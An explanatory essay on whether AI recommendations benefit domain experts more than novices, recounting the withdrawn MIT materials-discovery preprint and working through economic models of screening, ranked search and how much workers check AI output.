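# AI suggestions and human expertise: who gains from AI recommendations and who pays for false positives

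## The claim, its terms and the withdrawn study that spread it

Many AI systems produce ideas for people to test. A model trained on known compounds proposes new materials, while others list proteins that a drug might act on or lines of code that may contain a bug. Some of these ideas are good and many are bad. Finding out which usually takes time and money, such as a week in the laboratory or a programmer's afternoon, so the person who receives the list has to decide which ideas to test.

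A widespread claim is that AI recommendations are worth more to people who already know the subject. An expert discards the hopeless suggestions and tests the rest. Someone who knows less cannot tell the good suggestions from the bad, tests the wrong ones, and may end up worse off than without AI. The rival view is that AI helps weaker workers most, because it supplies knowledge that stronger workers already have. The usual example is a study of customer-support agents in which novices gained most from an AI assistant.

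Which view is right in a given setting matters to both workers and employers. If experts gain more, AI widens the gap between strong and weak workers, and long training in a subject keeps or even gains value. If weaker workers gain more, the gap narrows, and an employer might do best to give the tools to new recruits.

### The terms, with a car that will not start

Suppose a car will not start and a diagnostic app lists ten possible faulty parts. Each entry is a *suggestion*, meaning any output of an AI system that a person may accept, reject or test. Only one is right. The other nine are *false positives*, suggestions that the AI presents as good but that turn out to be bad. The app's *precision*, the share of its suggestions that are good, is therefore 10%. The garage tests a suggestion by replacing the part and trying the engine again, which costs $80. The *testing cost* includes this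 money, the time spent and the value of other work the garage could have done. *Screening* means deciding which suggestions to pursue before fully testing them.

*Domain expertise*, or knowledge of the task's subject, matters at the screening stage. An experienced mechanic listens to the engine and crosses seven entries off the list. If the right one is among the remaining three and she tries them in random order, she replaces two parts on average and spends $160. An apprentice who cannot rule anything out replaces five or six and spends $440 on average. He may know the app better than she does, but skill with an AI tool is separate from knowledge of engines and does not help him narrow the list.

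The mechanic does better with the app than the apprentice does, but she would do better without it too. The claim is about how much each of them *gains*, which depends on what each would have done without the app. Say the mechanic, working alone, would have replaced three parts for $240. The app saves her $80. Say the apprentice would have sent the car to a specialist for a flat $300. By trusting the list he loses $140. This is the harsh version of *complementarity*, meaning that AI help is worth more to people with more expertise. In this version, the novice ends up worse off with the help.

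If the app and what each person knows about engines stay the same, but the apprentice would otherwise have worked blindly through twenty parts at an average cost of $840, the same list, with the same nine false positives, saves him $400. That is five times what it saves her. This is the *levelling effect*, in which AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones.

A proper test of the claim therefore needs to measure how well experts and novices each do with and without AI. Much of what people cite in this debate has only two of these four measurements. It also helps to separate complementarity from the harm done by false positives. Experts might gain more than novices while novices still gain something, in which case there is complementarity but false positives leave neither group worse off on balance.

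The precision of AI suggestions can also change. *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (Winn, 2026) describes a component that MIT researchers added to materials-design models to help ensure that the designs are stable and practical. The approach could reduce the money and time laboratories spend screening out unusable designs. If software does more of the screening, experts' skill at it presumably matters less, so a finding about one generation of tools may not apply to the next.

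### The 2024 preprint

Much of the claim's fame comes from a single paper. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation" on arXiv, a server where researchers publish papers before peer review. Its numbers are useful only as a record of what people read and believed.

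Marginal Revolution reprinted the paper's abstract in full in a blog post of the same title, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. Toner-Rodgers wrote that an unnamed large US firm had randomised the introduction of a materials-discovery tool among 1,018 scientists in its research laboratory. In his account, as Dugan and Lahart summarised it in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (*Wall Street Journal*, November 2025), the scientists specified the properties they wanted in a compound and chose from recipes the tool generated. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, which led to a 39% rise in patent filings and a 17% rise in downstream product innovation.

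Toner-Rodgers reported that the output of the top researchers nearly doubled, while the bottom third saw little benefit. He attributed the difference to how well scientists screened the tool's suggestions. According to him, the tool automated 57% of idea generation, which shifted the scientists' work towards judging its candidates. The best scientists used their domain knowledge to put promising candidates first, while the others wasted resources testing false positives. He called this a complementarity between algorithms and expertise. He also reported that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work than before.

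Other details in the preprint closely fitted this explanation. The scientists had rated, on a scale of one to ten, what helped them to evaluate the tool's candidates. Those with better judgment gave higher marks to scientific training, experience with similar materials and intuition, but not to experience with similar AI tools. The firm later dismissed 3% of its researchers. Those in the bottom quarter for judgment had a nearly 10% chance of losing their jobs, compared with less than 2% for everyone else.

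The economist Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called the work "fantastic", and David Autor, a leading labour economist at MIT, said he was "floored" by it. In the month Toner-Rodgers posted the paper, he presented it at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service among the bodies that referred to it.

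The study was easy to believe because it appeared to combine a large sample, random assignment and a measured mechanism, which real studies of this question rarely do. Results also tend to look honest when they contradict their supporters' views. Dugan and Lahart pointed out that Autor hoped AI would narrow income gaps and that Acemoglu doubted it would do much for productivity, and the preprint contradicted them both.

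### MIT's statement and the withdrawal

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, thought the technology was too good for when the firm had supposedly deployed it. He knew of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. He wrote to Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025. They looked into the matter and took it to MIT's Committee on Discipline in February.

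MIT stated its position publicly on 16 May 2025 in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025). After a confidential internal review, it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the veracity of the research. MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to withdraw the paper from arXiv. When he did not, it asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. It also contacted the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted the paper, and said he was no longer at MIT. In a joint statement, Acemoglu and Autor said that they too had no confidence in the data or the research, and that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. They said they were speaking up because the paper was influencing projections about AI and science even though no journal had published it. arXiv then withdrew the paper.

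MIT did not disclose the outcome of its review, citing student privacy law and its own policy. It has not said publicly whether the experiment took place in any form or what exactly was wrong with the data.

### What outsiders doubted, and what the author replied

Ben Shindel, a materials scientist, gave the most detailed technical criticism in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, posted on the blog The BS Detector the day of MIT's statement. Some of his doubts were about the firm. Very few companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and fewer still spread them fairly evenly across fields as different as biomaterials and metal alloys. He could think of four candidates (3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning), but none fitted well. He also found it odd that a company would run such an elaborate trial on its own staff and then give the data to a first-year student instead of publishing the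 results itself.

Shindel's other doubts were about the measurements. To show that the materials were novel, Toner-Rodgers had compared the positions of atoms in their crystal structures with those in known materials, and had used a single similarity scale for all of them. Shindel objected that the scale doesn't mean the same thing for different types of material. A new alloy differs from known alloys by a very different amount than a new polymer differs from known polymers, and the preprint included no method for adjusting one to the other.

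The measure of quality had a similar weakness. It scored each material by its distance from target values for properties such as refractive index, which describes how strongly a material bends light. Shindel argued that industrial laboratories mostly work on durability, cost and ease of manufacture, which can't be reduced to a single number. Some physical properties also range over many powers of ten, so they would have dominated the score. Yet the preprint reported a statistically significant improvement in every category. Real trials on a subject this messy give mixed results, so the uniform success was a warning sign.

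He also asked why survey respondents with better judgment would give systematically higher marks to almost every kind of knowledge, a question that bears directly on screening. It is hard to think of a reason, except that the pattern suits the theory.

Dugan and Lahart found other problems by comparing drafts. The number of teams the scientists worked in fell from 421 in the April 2024 draft to 221 in the September one, and the share of idea generation that came from AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. Corning and 3M told the reporters that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. In January 2025, Corning had complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, about the web address corningresearch.com. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. He never responded to the complaint, and Corning won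 control of the address.

Toner-Rodgers gave a partial answer in a WhatsApp message to fellow students in May 2025, according to Dugan and Lahart. He maintained that he had worked with real data from a large materials company, but said he had faked the data-use agreement after the company wanted to pull out. He called this "a huge and embarrassing act of dishonesty". He did not return the reporters' calls. Shindel thought it more likely that the data were invented from the start, but admitted he would be embarrassed if a real laboratory turned out to have supplied them.

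Which of them is right hardly matters to the question of who gains from AI. Even by the author's own account, nobody can inspect the data, no company vouches for them, and basic facts differ between the drafts. The preprint's figures, including the 44% and the near-doubling at the top, are therefore not evidence of anything. They don't become evidence when a later document repeats them, however respectable the institution behind it.

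The withdrawal does not show the claim to be false, either, because withdrawing a report of an effect is different from reporting no effect. Anyone who came to believe in complementarity because of the preprint should return to what they believed before it, not become more doubtful. Shindel's objections concern the firm, the survey and the measurement of materials, not the general idea that knowledge helps people sort good suggestions from bad. That idea was plausible before Toner-Rodgers wrote about it, and its plausibility may have protected the paper from scrutiny. Shindel himself saw the press coverage in 2024, found the headline result unsurprising and did not open the preprint.

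### The evidence that remains

Because the preprint was withdrawn, the case for the claim has to rest on other work, and no single kind of study covers all of it. Theory can show when better screening makes a suggestion more valuable and when a careful worker would check suggestions at all, but not how good real people are at screening.

That requires observing real decisions. One study of drug companies tests the preprint's idea on different data, using genetic predictions about drug targets. The companies' choices are informative because they pay for their own failed tests, but expert companies differ from the rest in size and money as well as knowledge. Records from deployed systems, such as AI-written bug reports or the risk scores judges see when setting bail, show how many bad suggestions arrive and who has to deal with them, but often lack a comparison with similar people who had no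 AI.

Field experiments supply that comparison. Researchers give a tool to randomly chosen workers in their ordinary jobs and measure the gains for strong and weak workers separately. But they usually see only the finished work, not the suggestions workers rejected, so they can find complementarity or levelling without learning whether screening caused it. Controlled experiments test screening more directly. The experimenter knows whether each recommendation is right, shows it to people with more and less expertise, and counts the bad ones they accept and the good ones they reject. These experiments are less realistic, since a participant who accepts a bad recommendation seldom loses a month's work over it. Some add practice or feedback to test whether people can learn to judge AI output, which bears on how long poor screeners remain poor at it.

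## Theory: what a suggestion is worth to a good and a poor screener

The car in the last section needed only one part, so the garage could stop once the engine started. A laboratory or a software team often wants every good suggestion on a list and has to decide how many to pay to test. For some combinations of precision and testing cost, a one-line calculation supports the claim that experts gain more, but for others an expert's ability to screen suggestions adds no value.

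### The value of a list

A tool produces *N* suggestions, of which a share *q*, the tool's precision, are good. A screener sends a share *t* of the good suggestions and a share *f* of the bad ones to testing. A perfect screener has *t* = 1 and *f* = 0, and one who tosses a coin for each suggestion has *t* = *f* = 0.5. Each test costs *c*, and each good suggestion tested is worth *V*.

The screener tests *Nqt* good suggestions and earns *V* − *c* on each. The *N*(1 − *q*)*f* bad ones that slip through lose *c* apiece. The net value of the list is therefore:

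*N*[*qt*(*V* − *c*) − (1 − *q*)*fc*]

Suppose a model proposes 100 compounds, of which 10 are good. Each test costs $1,000, and each good compound found pays $8,000. A laboratory that tests everything earns $7,000 on each of the 10 good compounds and loses $1,000 on each of the other 90, for a net loss of $20,000. An expert who selects 80% of the good compounds and 10% of the bad ones tests 8 good and 9 bad, and gains $56,000 − $9,000 = $47,000. A novice who selects 60% of the good compounds and 50% of the bad ones tests 6 good and 45 bad. He earns $42,000 on the good ones and loses $45,000 on the bad ones, for a net loss of $3,000, so he would do better to ignore the tool.

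The novice passes a larger share of the good compounds than of the bad ones, so the pile he sends to testing is better than the raw list, but not by enough to make testing it worthwhile. A test costs *c* whatever the result and pays *V* if the compound is good, so it is worth running only if the probability *p* that the compound is good exceeds *c*/*V*, which here is 1/8, or 12.5%. A compound picked blindly from the list has a 10% chance of being good. One from the expert's pile has a 47% chance (8 in 17), and one from the novice's pile has an 11.8% chance (6 in 51).

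A novice who knew that last figure would ignore the list and lose nothing. He loses money only because he overrates his own screening, or perhaps the tool. Controlled experiments, discussed later, show that many people do misjudge their own ability. If the novice knows the figure, the expert still gains 47 and he gains nothing, which is complementarity without any harm from false positives. The harsher claim, that false positives hurt novices, holds only if novices misjudge their screening or the tool as well as lacking expertise.

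The one exception is when someone else pays for the tests. If the novice collects 8 for each good find and another person pays for all 51 tests, he gains 48 and has no reason to stop testing, however well he knows his limits.

### How good is good enough?

Odds show how much screening skill a list requires. The raw list has 1 good compound for every 9 bad ones, and screening multiplies those odds by *t*/*f*, which is 8 for the expert and 1.2 for the novice. One good find earns enough to pay for seven failures, so the tested compounds must include at least 1 good one for every 7 bad ones to break even. That requires a *t*/*f* of at least 9/7, or about 1.29, which is slightly higher than the novice's.

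Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, describe drug development in the same terms. Each screening stage multiplies the ratio of approvable to unapprovable candidates by the share of good ones it passes, divided by the share of bad ones it passes. Their screens include laboratory assays, animal studies and the "gut feelings" of experienced medicinal chemists. Because the stages multiply, weak screens can combine into a useful one. If a second novice, as poor as the first but prone to unrelated mistakes, checks the compounds the first one passed, together they pass 36% of the good compounds and 25% of the bad, and the loss of 3 becomes a gain of 2.7. Two novices who had learned from the same textbook would presumably make many of the same mistakes and gain less from working together.

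Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even as laboratory tools improved enormously. Chemists in the 1980s and 1990s, for example, learned to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year. In Scannell and Bosley's model, when good candidates are rare, a change of just 0.1 in the correlation between a screen's scores and the results in patients can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in brute-force efficiency. They suspect that the screens in use have become less valid on average, but this is a hypothesis, and other things changed over those sixty years. The sensitivity to screening quality follows from the model's arithmetic, so it also applies to an AI system that produces candidates by the thousand.

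### When the tool gets better

Now suppose precision rises to 50% and nothing else changes. Testing everything earns 300. The expert's screening earns only 275, because she saves 45 on bad compounds but discards 10 good ones that would have earned 70. Even her rejects have an 18% chance of being good, which is above the threshold. Her screening has no value here, and she and the novice can each earn 300 by testing the whole list.

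The table shows the values at several levels of precision. The last column gives the gap between the two people if each chooses the best of three options: screening, testing everything or ignoring the list.

| Precision | Test everything | Expert screens | Novice screens | Gap between best choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −60 | 18.5 | −26.5 | 18.5 |
| 10% | −20 | 47 | −3 | 47 |
| 15% | 20 | 75.5 | 20.5 | 55 |
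| 25% | 100 | 132.5 | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| 50% | 300 | 275 | 185 | 0 |

With these numbers, expertise is most valuable when precision is about 15%. Below about 2%, the list is so bad that even the expert should ignore it, and above 39%, it is so good that everyone should accept the suggestions without screening them. The novice's screening is worth using only when precision is between about 11% and 15%.

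The gap closes only if the novice knows that the tool has improved. If both people keep screening from habit, the expert earns 275 and the novice 185, a wider gap than at 10% precision. The novice lost money on false positives with the poor tool, but he now loses much more through under-reliance, because he throws away 20 good compounds.

The calculations so far assume that both people would earn nothing without the list, which is rarely true. Suppose that working through the list leaves no time for their own ideas, which would have earned the expert 100 and the novice 20. At 10% precision, neither gains by using the list. At 50%, both earn 300 from it, a gain of 200 for the expert and 280 for the novice. The novice gains more, so the same formula also produces the levelling effect.

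The table also holds *t* and *f* fixed, which probably overstates how well the expert screens. If developers improve a tool by removing the crudest false positives, such as designs that would fall apart, the remaining ones look right, and she would pass more than 10% of them.

### Cheap tests and scarce tests

A fall in the cost of testing has much the same effect as a rise in precision. If the cost of a test falls from 1 to 0.1 for the list with 10 good compounds, the threshold drops to 1.25%, testing everything gains 70, and the expert's screening gains 62.3. Once a test costs less than about 0.19, she should test every compound without screening. Mathematical proofs that a computer can check for almost nothing are close to the limiting case of free testing.

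The cost of a test matters only relative to the payoff, so a tenfold rise in the value of a good find would have the same effect. Very expensive tests also remove the gap, because then neither person should use the list. If a test costs 4, for example, the threshold is 50%, and even the expert's pile falls just short of it.

So far we have assumed that anyone can buy as many tests as they like, but many laboratories are limited, at least this year, by their number of machines, technicians or patients. Suppose a laboratory can run only ten tests, at the original price of 1 each. With 10% precision, the expert picks ten compounds from her pile of 17, finds 4.7 good ones on average and gains 27.6. The novice finds 1.2 on average and loses 0.6, so he should again test nothing from the list.

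With 50% precision and room for only ten tests, the result is quite different from the one in the table, because somebody has to choose which compounds to test. The expert's pile is now 89% good, and ten tests from it gain 61.1. The novice's pile is 55% good, and ten tests from it gain 33.6. The gap is 27.5, almost the same as with the poor tool. Making the tests free wouldn't close it either if there were still only ten, because a bad compound would still take the place of a good one.

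Whether better tools make screening skill obsolete thus depends partly on whether testing capacity can grow with them. A laboratory that is already testing as many compounds as it can also gains little from a longer list of the same quality. The expert already has 17 compounds for ten test places, and another hundred suggestions would help only if she could tell which of the good compounds were best.

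### Working down a ranked list

Real tools often give each suggestion a score instead of just sorting suggestions into two piles, and the user starts with the highest score. The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl built the main model of this kind of search. In their *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), the searcher wants a single success, such as a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. Even 30 building blocks, each either included or left out, give more than a billion possible designs.

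A predictive model gives every design a probability of success. The predictions may come from AI, a scientist's theory or intuition, or a mixture. The searcher ranks the designs from most to least likely to succeed and tests them one at a time. Agrawal and colleagues treat the ranked list as a *hazard function*, a term from survival statistics. The hazard at rank 7 is the chance that the seventh test succeeds if the first six have failed, just as the hazard at age 70 in a population is the chance that someone who has lived that long dies at that age.

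The best strategy, from a 1979 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, is to go down the list until a test succeeds or the next design's chance of success falls below the cost of a test. With the payoff set to 1, this stopping point is the *c*/*V* threshold again.

Suppose the top four designs have chances of success of 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and the threshold is still 12.5%. The searcher runs at most two tests, because only the first two designs are above the threshold. The chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, so the search succeeds 44% of the time. She always runs the first test and needs the second 70% of the time, which makes 1.7 tests on average. With a payoff of 8 and a cost of 1 per test, the search is worth 0.44 × 8 − 1.7, or about 1.8.

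Better predictions can change this in two ways. A sharper model might give the top design a 60% chance of success and the rest almost none, so the searcher stops after one test and the search is worth 3.8. Or the model might find more designs worth trying, with chances of 40%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Then she runs up to three tests, succeeds 64% of the time, and the search is worth about 3.1. Both lists are better than the old one, but she plans fewer tests with the first and more with the second. Agrawal and colleagues show that either can happen in general, so a laboratory's testing budget alone doesn't show whether its predictions have improved.

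An earlier paper, *Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022), also covers the case in which every good find counts, as in the worked example above. In that case, better predictions never reduce the number of tests, provided that a randomly chosen design isn't worth testing. One good compound doesn't make the next one redundant, so any design that rises above the threshold is worth testing.

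The best order of tests also depends on how much each success is worth. Suppose one design has a 50% chance of paying 8, another has a 10% chance of paying 40, and each test costs 1. Both have an expected payoff of 4 before the cost of testing, but the 10% design should be tested first. Weitzman's rule divides the cost of a test by the chance of success, subtracts the result from the payoff, and ranks designs by what remains, which is 30 for the 10% design and 6 for the 50% design. If the 10% design succeeds, the searcher can stop with the larger payoff. A chemist who can judge how valuable a success would be, as well as how likely it is, will therefore order the list better than one who can judge only the likelihood.

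The model explains why a better ranking is worth money, and therefore why someone who can improve on the tool's ranking gains from it, but it can't explain why a novice would be worse off. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the probabilities are unbiased and that the searcher acts on them correctly. Such a searcher encounters many false positives but never loses money on average, because she stops once she expects further searching to lose money. To derive the harsh version of the claim from this model, one would have to add people who believe the wrong probabilities.

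### Why testing capacity matters

Testing one design at a time works well when tests are quick. A drug trial can take years, so a company may have to start several at once, and then it can't save money by stopping after the first success. In the list with chances of 40%, 30% and 15%, the third design matters only if the first two fail and it succeeds. The chance of that is 6.3%, below the threshold, so the company starts only two trials. At least one trial succeeds 58% of the time, and the search is worth 2.6, compared with 3.1 for testing in sequence.

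When delay is costly, though, it makes sense to run slow tests side by side. Agrawal and colleagues find that speed helps sequential testing more than parallel testing, which produces two stable ways of working: slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence. The fast way may well be more profitable, but a laboratory has to invest in equipment and reorganise its work to adopt it, and can remain stuck with the slow one. Better predictions may then achieve rather little, because better predictions and faster testing are complements, each raising the return on the other. This explains the interest in "self-driving" laboratories, where robots run the tests and feed the results back into the predictive model.

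In the 2022 version, candidates pass through several imperfect screens before the final test, and the innovator uses Bayes' rule to revise each candidate's probability of success based on the results. If those intermediate screens are expensive or unreliable, fewer candidates are worth starting with, and a better initial list is also less valuable.

### Whether people have to do the judging

The screener in this arithmetic doesn't have to be human, but Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) argue in *AI in Science* that human judgment will stay necessary. They divide research into four stages (finding a question, finding an idea, designing candidates and testing them) and calculate scientific productivity by multiplying the productivity of each stage. Productivity at the design stage is the chance that a test succeeds, and at the testing stage it is the number of tests a scientist can run. A tool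 that produces more designs with the same chance of success therefore does not raise scientific productivity.

Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help at every stage, most of all with designs in fields that have plenty of data. They define judgment, roughly, as the ability to recognise what matters, practically and ethically, about a real or imagined situation. Scientists use it to weigh conflicting goals, such as a drug's strength and its safety, and to discard physically impossible designs. They also use it for *abduction*, which is guessing an explanation that would make a surprising fact unsurprising. Data are often sparse in such cases, so a model has few past examples to learn from. Scientists also need judgment to interpret test results. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Cavalli which found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after the arrival of AlphaFold, an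 AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because somebody had to check and interpret its predictions.

In their account, AI can "open" a task by reducing the need for narrow technical skill, or "close" it by helping only people who already have that skill, so experts don't always gain most. In the worked example, the list with 50% precision opens the task and the one with 10% precision closes it.

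Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that human judgment is needed. They acknowledge that their simple model of the design stage leaves judgment out. They assume only that matching human judgment will remain hard for AI for about ten years, and don't rule out that AI will eventually do it. One of their reasons is that experts rely on tacit knowledge, which they can't put into words. That was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write down the rules. Agrawal and colleagues concede that it is less clearly an obstacle for systems that learn from examples, which may pick up what the expert can't explain.

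To show what AI finds hard, Agrawal and colleagues use ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids before and after a change and has to work out the rule. They call this a quintessential case of abduction. Leading models scored about 9% in early 2024, and OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% by the end of the year. Scores fell to the low single digits on a harder version in 2025, but by January 2026 the best systems had reached 54.2%, against 60% for an individual human. Agrawal and colleagues expected the gap to narrow further but persist across the wide range of areas where human judgment excels. Grid puzzles are very different from a chemist's sense of which molecule will turn out to be toxic, but AI had nearly caught up on the researchers' own example before they finished editing.

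Other economists expect more of AI. Mullainathan and Rambachan, whose 2025 paper Agrawal and colleagues discuss at length, want algorithms to generate hypotheses and search for anomalies, with AI as a participant in research and not just a tool. But some evidence suggests that people still add something. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared ways of assessing whether quantitative social science can be reproduced, and reported the result in their title, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*. That result applies to the systems they tested and can't show how later ones will perform.

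AI could remove the expert's advantage over the novice by screening its own suggestions well, even if it didn't match human judgment in general. Suppose a second AI system screens the original 100 compounds as accurately as the expert does, before anyone sees the list. It keeps 17, of which 8 are good. The novice tests them all and gains 47, the same as the expert gained by screening the original list herself. If the expert screens the short list with the same accuracy as before, she gains only 43.9, so she too does better by testing them all. She keeps an advantage only if she can see something the software misses and the testing budget is too small to cover the whole list.

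## Theory: how much checking a worker chooses to do

So far the expert and the novice have each let through a fixed share of bad suggestions. In practice that share depends partly on how carefully they check. A lawyer can read an AI-drafted contract line by line, which takes an afternoon, or glance at the first page. She may sensibly choose to glance if her firm bears most of the loss from a bad contract.

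### The delegation and verification model

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker's choice of how much to check AI's work. The worker has one task, which he can do by hand or delegate to AI. If he delegates, he chooses how much effort *s*, from 0 to 1, to spend checking the result. If the AI has made an error, he detects it with probability φ(*s*), in which case he does the task himself.

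Workers differ in two abilities. *Execution efficiency*, β, measures how little effort a worker needs to do the task by hand. *Verification reliability*, α, measures how effectively a worker's checking effort catches errors. In Huang and colleagues' running example, a worker who puts in checking effort *s* catches a share φ(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*) of the AI's errors. A worker with α = 1 catches half of the errors at *s* = 0.5. At full effort, *s* = 1, that worker catches two thirds, while a worker with α = 0.1 catches only 17%.

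With their default numbers, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one. Checking costs him *s*, using the AI is free, and doing the task by hand costs 5(1 − β), which is 2.5 for a worker with β = 0.5. The employer gains more from a correct result (14) and loses more from a wrong one (12). It also bears 30% of the worker's effort costs, for instance through higher pay.

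If the worker with β = 0.5 works by hand, he gets 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0. If he delegates and doesn't check, he gets 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1. The lower success rate reduces his payoff by 1.4, but he saves 2.5 in effort.

Whether he should also check depends on α. Catching an error gives him a 75% chance of turning a loss of 6 into a gain of 8, which is worth 10.5. Redoing the task reduces his payoff by 2.5, so each error he catches is worth 8. The AI makes an error 35% of the time, so detection is worth 2.8 × φ(*s*). Each unit of checking effort reduces his payoff by 1. With α = 0.1, the first bit of checking returns only 0.56 per unit of effort and later effort returns even less, so he never checks. With α = 1, the first bit returns 5.6, and he should continue until the return falls to 1, at *s* ≈ 0.68. Checking becomes worthwhile when α exceeds 1/5.6, about 0.18.

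| Worker with β = 0.5 | Checking effort | AI errors caught | Success rate | Worker's payoff | Employer's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| AI, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, α = 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 71% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| AI, α = 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| AI, α = 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Every worker in the table is better off with AI, and better checkers gain more. The employer is worse off with AI than without it when α is below about 0.37. It loses even when the worker has α = 0.3 and checks quite hard.

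The employer's loss doesn't depend on any misjudgment, just as with the novice whose tests someone else paid for. The worker with α = 0.1 knows exactly how often the AI is wrong and how bad he is at noticing, and he acts correctly on both facts, but his employer still loses 1.85 per task.

AI can also change which workers an employer wants to keep. Without AI, a slow worker (β = 0.2) is worth 6.3 and a faster one (β = 0.5) is worth 6.75. Suppose the slow worker is a good checker (α = 1) and the faster one is a poor checker (α = 0.1). With AI, the slow worker is worth 8.1 and the faster one 4.9. An employer that requires 6.4, as in the paper's example, would dismiss the slow worker without AI and the faster one with it.

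### Small differences in ability, large differences in behaviour

At β = 0.5, checking effort rises smoothly from zero once α passes 0.18. Delegation changes more abruptly because, in the model, each task a worker hands over changes his payoff by the same amount. He should delegate everything if that amount is positive and nothing otherwise.

Two workers with α = 0.1 can make opposite choices even if one has β = 0.71 and the other β = 0.73. Working by hand would give them payoffs of 3.05 and 3.15, and delegating without checking would give either of them 3.1. So the slightly slower worker delegates every task and succeeds 65% of the time, while the slightly faster one delegates none and succeeds 75% of the time. Each worker gains only 0.05 by making the better choice, but the employer gets 4.9 from the slower worker and 7.1 from the faster one.

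The jump is sharp because the model assumes that every delegated task is worth the same. Huang and colleagues also added a small burden that rises with the square of the share delegated, such as the trouble of fitting AI into more of one's work. Delegation then rises steeply as β falls, instead of jumping. The worker with β = 0.71 delegates only a quarter of his tasks, and a worker delegates everything only once β is 0.68 or lower.

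Near these boundaries, a more accurate AI can leave the employer worse off. A fast worker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.1 gets 3.5 by hand and would get 3.1 by delegating, so he ignores the AI. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, delegating gives him 3.8, so he switches. His success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer's value drops from 7.2 to 6.2. With the slower worker, who was already delegating without checking, the same upgrade raises the employer's value from 4.9 to 6.2.

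Becoming better at checking can also lower a worker's success rate, though by less. A worker with β = 0.8 starts to delegate and check when his α reaches about 0.35, and his success rate then falls from 75% to 74%.

An employer could respond by giving workers more of a stake in the result. For the worker with β = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the difference between a right and a wrong result is worth 14. It would have to rise to about 25, almost as much as the employer's own 26, before he went back to working by hand. If the employer can observe checking, it could pay for that instead. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, the amount Huang and colleagues try, checking starts at an α of 0.14 instead of 0.18. This worker's α is still too low for him to start checking, and even at full effort his success rate would be only 69%. To do better than that, he would have to improve at checking or stop delegating.

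### How much depends on the assumptions

All the losses in the example occur because the AI is less accurate than the worker. If the AI were right 80% of the time and nothing else changed, the worker who never checks would be worth 8.8 to the employer, compared with 6.75 when he works by hand. The gap between him and the worker with α = 1 would shrink from 3.6 to 1.5, much as higher precision closed the gap in the screening example. The argument therefore applies to tasks that people still do better than AI but that AI does more cheaply, and nobody should expect a given task to stay in that group.

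The example also gives all workers the same 75% success rate by hand, which is odd if checking well takes domain expertise. Suppose the worker with α = 1 also succeeds 90% of the time by hand. She still prefers to delegate and check because it saves effort, but she gains only 0.4 from AI, while the poor checker gains 1.1. Her success rate falls to 85%, and the employer loses. Complementarity in the original example therefore depends on treating skill at checking as separate from skill at the task. If the same workers are good at both, the levelling effect can return, at least in what workers gain.

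Checkers in the model also never reject a correct answer, though real checkers sometimes do. If the worker with α = 1 and the usual 75% success rate wrongly rejected 10% of the AI's correct answers and redid them, her success rate with the AI would fall from 80% to about 78.5%. Huang and colleagues encountered this problem when they fitted the model to data on a single radiologist, and they first dropped cases in which the radiologist seemed to overrule a correct AI answer. Working alone, the radiologist matched the expert labels in 45% of 38 chest X-ray cases, compared with 37% for the AI and 39.5% for the radiologist with the AI. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to set the parameters, and it doesn't test the model.

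Workers may also be wrong about the AI's accuracy. Suppose the worker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.1 believes the AI is right 70% of the time when it is right only 65% of the time. He delegates expecting a payoff of 3.8 but gets 3.1, less than the 3.5 he would have had by doing the task by hand, so both he and his employer lose. Too little trust can hurt the worker but help the employer. A worker with β = 0.65 who thinks the AI is right only 60% of the time does the task by hand, which lowers his own payoff by 0.35 but raises his employer's from 4.9 to 7.0.

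Relaxing two other assumptions makes less difference. When Huang and colleagues let tasks vary in difficulty, with the AI's accuracy falling faster than the worker's on harder tasks, the boundaries become less sharp, but some workers still improve and others still get worse. Limiting workers' time makes over-reliance more common, because a slow worker with many tasks may not have time to do them all by hand, even if he would prefer to.

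The model's most serious omission is probably learning. The worker faces one task with fixed abilities, so how much he checks today does not affect how well he can check next year.

### When unreliable AI reduces effort

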